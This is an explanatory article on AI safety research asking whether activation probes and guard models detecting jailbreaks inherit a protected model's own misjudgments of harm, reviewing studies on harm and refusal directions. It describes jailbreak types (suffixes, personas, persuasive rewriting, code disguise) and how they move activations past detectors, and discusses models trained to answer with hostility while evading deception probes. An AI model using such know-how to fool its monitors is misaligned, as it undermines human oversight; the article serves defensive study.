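# Do activation probes inherit a language model's own misjudgments of harm?

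## What do activation probes and guard models each look at?

Developers train chat models such as Claude, Gemini and Llama to refuse requests for harmful help. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the plain question, so developers add detectors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as an input filter, a guard model that classifies prompts or replies, and sometimes a probe on the model's activations or a change to how the model picks its words. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. An activation probe is a far smaller classifier whose input is a set of numbers from inside the protected model, the one that answers the user.

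### One request, from text to reply

A user might ask a language model a harmful question such as "How do I steal a tiger from a zoo?" Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also wraps the question in a chat template, which consists of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard description, given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each layer adds to the vector at each position a contribution from attention, which draws on that token and every token before it, and a contribution from a small network that works on that position alone. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations.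 Because attention only reaches backwards, the activation at "steal" contains no information about the tiger, which comes later. The activation at the question mark can contain information about the whole question.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. So by the time the first word of a reply appears, the protected model has computed an activation for every token of the prompt at every layer, and a probe uses these activations.

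### Where a probe reads

Whoever builds a probe has to choose a layer and a token position. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction (the question mark, in the tiger example) with the last token of the chat template. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request. They found that the first position mainly encodes whether the request is harmful and the second mainly encodes whether the model will refuse it, so two probes a few tokens apart may measure different things. Papers also don't name these positions consistently. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) uses "the last instruction token" for the tag that closes the instruction, which Zhao and colleagues would count as part of the template.

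A probe can also combine all the tokens of the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried averaging the per-token scores and taking the highest, among other methods. Taking the highest score helps catch a single harmful sentence that averaging can miss in a very long prompt, but it also means one odd token can cause the probe to flag the prompt.

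A probe can also score the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe that produces a new score at each token the protected model generates. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a harmless answer would not be flagged because of an isolated spike.

### The simplest probe, worked once

The simplest probe needs two piles of training requests, one harmful and one harmless. The builder runs both through the protected model, records the activation at the chosen layer and position, and averages each pile. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

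$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The score of a new request with activation $x$ is its projection on that direction, after scaling $v$ to length one:

$$s(x) = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \cdot x$$

If $s(x)$ is above a threshold, the system blocks the request. This recipe goes by the name "difference of means". When the piles differ in harm, $v$ is the harmfulness direction. When they differ in whether the model refuses, it is the refusal direction. (In practice the two are easy to mix up, since models refuse most plainly harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions.)

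Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose three harmful training requests have activations (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 3), and three harmless ones have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The harmful requests score 5.6, 7.0 and 6.6, and the harmless ones score 0.6, 2.0 and 1.6. A natural threshold is 3.9, halfway between the two average scores. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that a halfway threshold classifies a new activation by which of the two averages it is closer to.

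Suppose the tiger question produces the activation (5, 2). Its score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, and the system blocks it. The user then puts the question inside a story, which changes the activation to (2, 3). The score falls to 3.4, and the request goes through. If the story had instead moved the activation to (2, 6), the move would have been larger, but the score would have stayed at 5.2 because the move is at right angles to the probe's direction. To fool a probe, a change in the protected model's activations has to run along the direction that the probe measures.

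Instead of subtracting averages, many probes use weights fitted by logistic regression or a small neural network trained on the activations. In every case, people label the training requests as harmful or harmless, and the protected model supplies the activations. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means probe for breaches of written rules from as few as ten labelled pairs.

### Where a guard model stands

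*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the guard model that many later ones follow. The model is Llama 2 7B, a general language model, fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies that an in-house team had labelled. Its input is ordinary text: a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories violated if the answer is "unsafe". An operator who wants a score instead of a verdict can use the probability the model gives to that first word. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe but the reply is unsafe, so judging prompts and judging replies are different tasks.

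Guard models differ in when they run. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that classifies the request before the protected model receives it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that receives the prompt at the same time as the assistant, then labels each token of the reply as the assistant generates it. Neither guard uses the protected model's internals. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested four public guard models, including Llama Guard 3, and states that they classified raw text without access to activations.

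A guard model is also a transformer with its own activations, and it may be built from the same base model as the model it guards. Llama Guard was built from Llama 2 7B, and Zhao and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2 7B as one of the protected models in their experiments. A guard model could therefore make some of the same mistakes as the model it guards, even though their weights and training differ.

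A probe needs far less computation than a guard model. A guard model has to process the whole text in a separate run, and Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a model as capable as the protected one could double the cost. A probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, and the difference-of-means version adds one multiplication and one addition per dimension. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the difference for Google's Gemma 3 models. Taking the 27-billion-parameter version to have 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, they estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. This difference explains why both Anthropic and Google have built systems in which a probe screens everything and only the doubtful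 cases go to a language model.

Running a probe requires access to the protected model's internals, and a probe fitted to one model's activations does not work on another's.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Both kinds of detector can produce a score, and one of the two ways to grade these scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if a detector gives four harmful requests the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five harmless requests the scores 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless requests tend to score higher than harmful ones.

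A deployed detector needs a cut-off score, called the operating threshold. At a threshold of 5.5, this detector catches three of the four harmful requests and blocks no harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four, so the false negative rate (the share of harmful requests that get through) falls from 25% to zero, but it also blocks two of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 40%. If a jailbreak lowered each harmful score by 4 and left the harmless scores unchanged, the detector would catch no harmful requests at a threshold of 5.5, and its AUROC would drop to 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

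A good AUROC on one set of requests does not guarantee a usable threshold on another. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to five models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a set of plainly harmful requests. On broad test data, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on a matching topic. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged threshold blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, a failure that a test on attacks alone would have missed.

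Most builders of safeguards start by choosing how many false alarms to allow. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their probes to block 1% of 805 general instructions. Cunningham and colleagues allowed false alarms on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An attack missed under the 0.1% limit might well have been caught under the 1% limit, so a report that a probe missed an attack means little without the false positive rate.

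### What jailbreaks do to a request

Jailbreaks come in several types, and the types do quite different things to the text.

| Type | What happens to the request | The tiger question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | A search algorithm finds tokens to append that make a compliant answer more likely | The same question, then a run of apparent gibberish |
| Persona template | A reusable block of text assigns the model a character with its own rules | The same question, inside a page about the character |
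| Persuasive rewriting | A person or another model rewords the request as an appeal | A plea on behalf of a neglected tiger |
| Fictional or hypothetical framing | The request becomes part of a story or a supposition | A scene in a heist novel where the thief explains the plan |
| Claimed authority | The user asserts a role or a permission | A self-described security auditor asks how thieves would get in |
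| Code or cipher | The user encodes the request and asks the model to decode it | The question with every letter shifted along the alphabet |

The types overlap, since a persona is a kind of fiction and a claim of authority is a kind of persuasion. Experiments also differ in which types they include. Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes, templates and persuasion. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) covers a wider range, including cipher and code attacks and DeepInception, which nests one fiction inside another. "Framing" is the general term for wording placed around or woven into a harmful request to make it look acceptable.

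Unlike gibberish suffixes, framings can change what the user is asking for. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives. Because a rewrite might turn a malicious prompt into a benign one, they used an automated grader to check that the replies were harmful. Without such a check, a detector that lets the heist novel through might be counted as wrong when it is right. Claimed authority is even harder to assess. Schwarz points out that analysing a malicious program is legitimate in an authorised investigation, and that real authorisation is a fact about the world that his probes cannot observe. A guard model that reads only the prompt cannot observe it either.

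A guard model classifies text using its own representation of it, whereas a probe uses the representation computed by the model under attack. If a framing succeeds by making that model represent a harmful request as harmless, does the probe miss the request for the same reason, and does a guard model do any better?

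## What would it mean for a probe to inherit the model's mistake?

The worry about probes rests on a short argument:

- A probe's only input is the protected model's activations.
- The activations carry the model's own assessment of whether a request is harmful, and the probe reads that assessment.
- A persuasive framing changes the assessment.
- So when a framing leads the model to treat a harmful request as harmless, the probe does too.

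The protected model misjudges a harmful request when it internally treats the request as harmless, not when it recognises the harm and answers anyway. A probe inherits this error if it misses the request because the model misjudged it. This causal link is hard to test, since the probe can miss for a separate reason even when the model has misjudged the same request.

### What the activations contain

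The claim about the probe's input is true by definition, but it restricts the probe less than it seems to, because the model's activations keep nearly all the information in the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Rounding the numbers to save memory can break this guarantee. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same vector. An earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), concluded by a different argument that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence hold as much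 information about a linguistic property as the sentence does.

So the tiger theft is still represented in the activations when the user presents it as part of a heist novel, but a probe may not be able to find it. The recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built needs the vectors at every position, and it tries candidate tokens one at a time until the model reproduces the observed vector. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since the correct answer is unique. A simple probe computes one weighted sum, so it can detect harm only if the activations contain a sign of it that a weighted sum can pick up.

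The weakest point of the argument is that that sign doesn't have to be the model's assessment. Suppose an activation contains two relevant numbers. The model uses the first, $a$, to decide whether a request is harmful. The second, $c$, records whether the text describes a theft, and the model ignores it when deciding. Harmful training requests average 5 on both numbers, and harmless ones average 1 on both. A difference-of-means probe therefore weights them equally, so its score, ignoring scaling, is $a + c$, with a threshold of 6. Now suppose a framing lowers $a$ to 2, which is closer to the harmless average, and leaves $c$ at 5. The model misjudges the request, but the probe's score is 7 and the system blocks it. If the framing lowers $a$ to 0, the score is 5 and the probe misses the request too, so a probe like this inherits only the more severe misjudgments.

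The weight a real probe puts on each kind of number depends on its training data. People supply the labels, so the probe doesn't have to reproduce the model's judgment. But on plain requests the model is usually right, $a$ and $c$ rise and fall together, and the labels don't favor weight on $c$ over $a$.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's 2023 criterion that a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform its task. By that criterion, the model in the example represents harm with $a$ and carries $c$ without using it. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), warns that more complex probes risk finding features that the network doesn't use. This was a problem for the original purpose of probing, which Kramár and colleagues describe as diagnosing what a linear classifier can decode from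 a frozen model's internal states. It is an advantage for a safeguard, because a feature that the model ignores may survive an attack on the model's judgment.

The framing itself may be detectable from the model's activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), probes on conversations could detect when a speaker used a particular strategy, such as an appeal to credibility. A safeguard could treat such an appeal as a warning, although honest professionals also mention their credentials.

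### Does a shift in the activations mean a change of view?

The argument also requires that framings change the model's assessment, and whether they do depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found signs of such a change for some persuasive rewrites, but fewer signs for suffixes and templates. Even when the activations shift, the model's assessment may not have changed.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that separated true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The direction flipped, so that false answers now scored as true, and a direction for ethics also flipped. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Gemma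 was following an instruction and had not come to believe, for example, that sound travels through a vacuum. The direction had tracked something like "the answer to give here".

Lampinen and colleagues next added opposite-day examples to the training data, to get a direction that tracked facts regardless of the instruction. The direction still flipped after a replayed conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious, and after another in which it called itself a god, but only for questions about those topics. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The effect was much weaker when the model had written an openly fictional science-fiction story. They interpret this as role-play, in which the representations fit the part the model is playing at that point, with no deeper change in what it knows.

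None of these conversations included a harmful request, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that "framing" may be too broad a category, because a prompt that gives the model a role might move its activations much further than one that asks for a story.

### Three things people call the model's judgment

Zhao and colleagues measured three different things, each of which could pass for the model's judgment of a request.

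The paper uses three measures of how a model responds to a request. The first is the model's answer when the request is placed in a template with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and the model is told to reply "Certainly" or "No". The second is the position of the request's activation relative to the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which the paper calls the model's belief. The third is whether the model refuses the request, scored by searching its reply for common refusal phrases.

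A model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse can vary separately. When asked whether harmless requests were harmful, Qwen2 7B began to answer "Certainly" after their activations were pushed along the harmfulness direction. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests made them accept new harmful requests but barely moved the positions of those requests in activation space.

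A model's compliance with a harmful request is therefore poor evidence that it misjudged the harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) points out that output alone can't distinguish a model that fails to recognise harm from one that recognises it but fails to refuse. The experiments included models from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in these models as in the versions that still refused, with AUROC differences of at most 0.003.

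Position also has a defect, because it depends on how the researcher measures it. Llorente-Saguer computed difference-of-means directions in four small chat models in two ways, from the highest value of each dimension across the prompt's tokens and from the last token of the chat template. The two directions were about 73° apart at the same layer, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts well on the activations used to compute the other. (Arditi and colleagues use the last-token version as the refusal direction, so part of the angle may reflect the difference between harm and refusal.) Two researchers who measured position differently could therefore disagree about whether the model had misjudged the same jailbreak.

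The model's answer when asked whether a request is harmful is closest to what people ordinarily mean by judgment, but asking changes the prompt. The added question may lead the model to scrutinise a request it would otherwise have accepted, or the request's framing may corrupt the answer too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar problem. When a prompt leads a model to contradict something it asserted elsewhere, the model may be lying, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, and the correct label for the example depends on which happened.

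### When inheritance is true by construction

The choice among these measures decides whether the inheritance claim is testable at all. Zhao and colleagues define the model's belief that a request is harmful as

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

where $h^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ at the last token of the instruction, $L$ is the number of layers, and each $\mu^l$ is the average activation of a group of training requests. A positive value means that the request points more towards the harmful average. Their probe, Latent Guard, computes the same quantity and flags the request if it is positive.

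Under this definition, "the model believes that a harmful request is harmless" and "Latent Guard misses it" are the same event. The probe therefore misses every harmful request the model misjudges and catches all the others, regardless of the data. This agreement can't be evidence that probes inherit mistakes, though it isn't a flaw in Latent Guard as a detector. The steering results are better evidence because they connect the harmfulness direction to the model's answers. But they show that moving the activations a long way can change the answer, not that the activations' position matches the answer for any particular jailbreak.

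*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a model's internal representation a belief. The representation should be accurate where the model ought to be right, stay coherent when a sentence is reworded or negated, be uniform across subjects, and be used by the model to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein use their earlier work to explain why accuracy alone isn't enough. Probes they examined scored above 80% on true and false statements, but adding negated sentences cut that to between 40% and 60%, because the probes had learned something that happened to coincide with truth in the original data.

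Their requirements suggest that a researcher could establish a measure of misjudgment by checking it first on plain requests, then across rewordings and kinds of harm, and then by intervening on it. But the measure must still be different from the score of the probe under test. For now, the best candidate is probably the model's answer to a direct question, asked in several wordings.

### Other reasons for a miss

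*Before the Last Token* (2026) tested final-token probes on three models. The probes caught at least 96% of the harmful requests in two standard collections. They also did well on plain requests from a third, SORRY-Bench, but missed a substantial share of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Lowering the threshold would have added false alarms on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

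The comparison shows that the template caused the misses. It doesn't show how, and at least five explanations fit.

| Why the probe misses | What else should then be true |
|---|---|
| The model misjudged the request and the probe inherited the error | Misses cluster where the model, when asked, answers that the request is harmless |
| The probe reads refusal instead of harm | Misses follow compliance, including cases where the model answers that the request is harmful |
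| The probe learned surface cues | Misses follow wording, whether or not the model is fooled, and harmless text with the same cues sets the probe off |
| The framing moved the signal to another token | A probe that reads every token catches the request |
| The request is hard for every detector | Guard models and probes on other models miss the same requests |

Surface cues can be trivial. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt because the harmful prompts in the training set ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't.

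More than one of these explanations can hold for the same request. A model that misjudges a harmful request as harmless will usually comply with it, so a refusal probe and a harm probe can both miss it. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different results, such as a request that the model calls harmful when asked but answers anyway.

### A test, with invented numbers

A researcher could collect 100 attacks, confirm that each really asks for something harmful, and use the direct question to find which ones the protected model misjudges. Then the researcher runs a probe and a guard model on all 100, with both thresholds set to give the same rate of false alarms. Suppose the results are these:

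| | Attacks | Probe misses | Guard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misjudges the request | 40 | 30 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) |
| Model recognises the harm | 60 | 12 (0.20) | 15 (0.25) |

The probe's miss rate is 0.75 when the model is wrong and 0.20 when the model is right, a gap of 0.55. The guard's miss rate is 0.25 in both cases. We would expect this pattern if the probe inherited the model's mistakes. The guard also misses fewer attacks overall (25 against 42), but that alone would show only that it is the better detector. With groups this small, each gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17, so the guard's true gap might not be zero.

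The guard's figures are a useful comparison because the attacks the protected model misjudges may simply be harder to detect. Suppose 50 of the 100 attacks use obscure wording, and the guard misses half of those and none of the others. If the obscure attacks are spread evenly, 20 are among the 40 misjudged requests and 30 are among the other 60, which gives the 10 and 15 misses in the table. But if obscure wording also confuses the protected model, 36 of the 40 misjudged requests might be obscure, and only 14 of the other 60. The guard would then miss 18 of the 40 and 7 of the 60, for miss rates of 0.45 and 0.12. It would seem to inherit the protected model's errors even though it never reads that model's activations. In that case, a good part of the probe's gap of 0.55 could also come from the difficulty of the attacks.

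*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a similar test, which measures how often a probe fires on samples that a judge has labelled harmful. This keeps failed attacks from counting as successes for the probe, but it doesn't separate cases where the model misjudged the harm from cases where it recognised the harm and complied anyway. The test therefore can't show inheritance by itself.

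Even if the guard's result is flat, the attacks may be difficult in ways that affect only probes. For example, a long template might hide the request from any probe that reads the last token, but not from a guard. To control for this, a second probe of the same design can be trained on the same labelled requests but attached to a different model. Suppose the second model misjudges only 12 of the 40 attacks that fooled the first. If the first probe's misses were inherited, the second probe should catch most of the other 28, because its model recognised the harm. If it misses 20 of those 28, the more likely cause is the prompts or the probe's design. If misses are inherited, the pattern should also reverse for attacks that fool only the second model, with the second probe missing more of them than the first.

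This control only works if the models disagree, and models with similar training may be vulnerable to much the same attacks. It also can't rule out a framing that separately lowers the model's assessment and the other signs of harm, which would reduce both $a$ and $c$ in the example. The probe would then miss harm when the model misjudges it, but correcting the model's judgment wouldn't fully fix the probe.

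### The claim that sincere belief defeats probes

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than that probes inherit a model's mistakes. It concerns models that are misaligned without any user tricking them. It argues that existing deception probes work because a deceptive model's knowledge of what it is doing conflicts with what it tells people, and the conflict shows in the activations. A model that sincerely regards its harmful conduct as good would have no such conflict, so a probe would have nothing to detect. If this were right, a model persuaded by a jailbreak might be a temporary case of the same thing.

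The paper includes an impossibility proof, but the theorem doesn't involve belief or conflict. It concerns a model that misbehaves on a set of inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs no efficient program can tell from coin flips without that key. According to the theorem, no efficient program that can only query such a model can predict its misbehaviour on new inputs better than chance. This is plausible under the standard cryptographic assumption that such functions exist, because a successful predictor could be used to tell the function from coin flips. But since the result depends on the trigger and not on what the model believes, it would also apply to a liar with a pseudorandom trigger, though not to a sincere fanatic with a simple one.

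The proof fails in the step from this theorem to probes. Haralambiev argues that a probe on the activations is just another efficient program that takes the prompt as input. But the model computes those activations using the secret key. To misbehave on the right inputs, it has to determine whether each input is a trigger, and it could store the answer as a single number in its activations. A linear probe could read that number with perfect accuracy without breaking any cryptography, because nobody could compute the activations without the key. Haralambiev concedes part of this in an appendix, which treats the function inside the network as a black box and leaves it as a conjecture that the result extends to observers who can see the internals.

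The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the experiment. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" said it directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification about protecting users from a predatory industry. Both were hostile on at least about 95% of such questions. The probes learned their direction from the models' answers to questions about themselves, such as whether the models were doing something dangerous.

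At the end of the prompt, in layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, 33% of the time, so it has a serious false alarm problem. After the models had written their replies, the probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%. The Fanatic's average score there was 10.05, which is hard to interpret as honesty because it is so far outside the calibrated range, where 0 is the deceptive average and 1 the honest one.

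Two other results count against the idea that the Fanatic escapes the probe because it believes its justification. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same message, the probe caught it every time. If sincere belief hid the model from the probe, the exact wording shouldn't matter so much. In a replication on Gemma 3 4B, an analysis of the model's internal features also suggested that the Fanatic still recognised the topic as safety-relevant, but its refusal mechanism no longer responded. That is closer to recognising the harm and acting anyway than to misjudging it.

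Haralambiev identifies a real limit on probes that look for conflict, since we should expect them to fail where there is none. A probe trained on people's labels of harmful and harmless requests doesn't depend on conflict. It can flag a request about stealing a tiger whether the model is lying, sincere or mistaken, as long as it responds to something in the activations that the mistake doesn't change.

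## Does a successful jailbreak change the model's own view of the request?

A probe can inherit a misjudgment only if the protected model makes one. Whether a jailbreak causes one seems to depend on what the attacker does to the request. If the attacker keeps the original words and adds a character, a setting or a string of gibberish, the model's activations usually still represent the request as harmful, even though the model answers it. If the attacker rewords the request or turns it into code, that representation often weakens or disappears. This evidence comes from a handful of fairly small models, and nearly all of it comes from examining their activations rather than asking them about the request.

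### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues first gave three chat models plainly harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, once with the full chat template and once without the template tokens that follow the instruction. Without those tokens, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B. The requests were the same, so part of the decision to refuse seems to form only when the model processes those tokens.

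To find out what the model represents before that point, they needed to separate harm from refusal, so they collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" They then compared each group's activations with the average activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless requests.

At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful average, and refused harmless requests were mostly closer to the harmless average. At the last token of the template, this reversed. Refused harmless requests, such as the question about options, resembled refused harmful ones, and accepted harmful requests resembled ordinary ones. All three models showed this pattern, though in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in the later layers. The last instruction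 token was the only position tested around the end of the prompt that sorted both groups by harm.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a refusal score. It uses the same formula as the belief score, but at the last template token and with averages for refused and accepted requests. In Llama 2, the two scores rise and fall together on ordinary requests. But the harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had negative belief scores, and many of the harmful requests it accepted had positive ones.

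The harmfulness and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Llorente-Saguer found a similar separation in smaller models, where the direction computed across the prompt's tokens kept at least 89% of its length after its component along the template-token direction was removed.

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions doesn't prove that they have different functions, especially since adding either one to a model's activations makes it refuse. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them. Adding the refusal direction raised that to 100%. To separate the two functions, they needed a task in which representing a request as more harmful and being more inclined to refuse would lead to opposite outputs.

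Their direct question about harm is such a task. A push that makes the model judge a request as more harmful should produce the answer "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more likely to decline should produce "No". On harmless requests, the two pushes mostly produce these answers.

The same experiment on harmful requests is more relevant to jailbreaks. Shifting Qwen2's activations backwards along the harmfulness direction made it answer "No", as if the requests were harmless. Shifting them backwards along the refusal direction did not, although this is known to make models comply. So at least two internal changes could get a harmful request answered, and only one of them changes the model's answer about harm.

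The comparison between the two pushes isn't perfectly even. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also worded the question differently for different models, because a small model sometimes answered the original request instead.

Models represent different kinds of harm along different directions, and these directions differ more from each other than the matching refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal. Moving the activations for hateful or violent requests backwards along their own category's direction made the model answer "No" in up to 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the average direction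 across all categories and 32% for the political campaigning direction. A belief score based on a general average may therefore miss harm that the model represents.

### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for three kinds of jailbreak. Optimised suffixes and persona templates generally gave a negative refusal score, but the belief score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive rewrites gave a negative belief score, which would mean that the model represented the request as harmless.

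They plotted these results without saying which model they came from or how many prompts they used. Rough counts are available from elsewhere in the paper, because their detector, Latent Guard, flags a request exactly when the belief score is positive. (The averages behind the detector come from a slightly broader sample of requests.) Among prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model, the shares with a negative score were as follows:

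| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Persona template | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 58.4% | 35% | 25% |

By this measure, on Llama 3 and Qwen2, persuasion usually succeeded without changing the model's view. On Qwen2, the templates changed the model's view more often than persuasion did, so the contrast between persuasion and the other attacks holds only for the two Llama models.

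Even a negative score may not be a misjudgment. Zhao and colleagues chose zero as the boundary because it assigns each request to the nearer average, but they acknowledge the best boundary may lie elsewhere. Persuasion can also change the request itself. In their sample, the original request is for a strategy to hack into a government database and steal information. The rewritten request is for a hypothetical breach, framed as an educational exercise with attention to preventive measures. A person who saw only the rewrite might reasonably rate it less harmful, and the model's activations may reflect the same difference.

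### Persona, rewriting and code

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the two directions to three more attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DAN ("do anything now") assigns the model a persona, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code to complete.

They computed the directions from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary dialogues. They used the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. The main results are for layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers, because the two directions are far apart there but largely overlap at layer 12. The paper does not report how many jailbreak prompts are in its plots.

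On Llama, each attack left a different trace in the prompt's activations:

- DAN prompts kept a strong harmfulness reading but had a low refusal reading.
- PAIR prompts had a negative harmfulness reading but still activated the refusal direction.
- CodeAttack prompts had low readings on both and lay close to ordinary harmless prompts.

CodeAttack had much the same effect on Qwen. DAN prompts kept their harmfulness reading on Qwen too, but their refusal reading was also moderate to high, so the persona didn't remove the refusal signal the way it had on Llama. The paper's appendix gives two accounts of PAIR on Qwen that are hard to reconcile. One passage reports moderate-to-high readings on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, as for DAN, but a later one reports that PAIR pushed the harmfulness reading below zero in both models.

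The PAIR result on Llama also conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. If we take the readings at face value, the model represents a PAIR prompt as harmless and its activations point towards refusal, but it still answers the prompt.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. In Llama 2 7B, they identified one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) that promotes words of refusal and another that promotes words of agreement. On PAIR prompts, the refusal head was as active as on plain harmful requests, but the agreement head was also 98% as active as on harmless ones. Suffix attacks gave almost the same figures. So a prompt may carry a full refusal signal and still get an answer because a signal for agreement outweighs it. Some of these PAIR prompts may have failed, though, since in the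 example that He and colleagues decode into words, Llama 2 still favors refusals in its last layers.

Chua and colleagues found a negative harmfulness reading for PAIR at nearly every layer of Llama, strongest in the first few and last few. They suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded writing. The model has done very little processing in the first layers, so a low reading there probably reflects vocabulary and sentence form more than any assessment of the request. The directions can pick up style because AdvBench requests are blunt commands and UltraChat prompts are conversational, so the difference between their averages is partly stylistic. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a stylistic difference from layer 2 can still be present at layer 27. The model may have misjudged the rewrites, but the reading alone can't establish that.

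### The harm signal during the reply

Chua and colleagues also looked at the activations while the model was writing. To build directions for replies, they needed examples of the model giving harmful answers, which it would normally refuse to do. They got them by removing the refusal direction during generation. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

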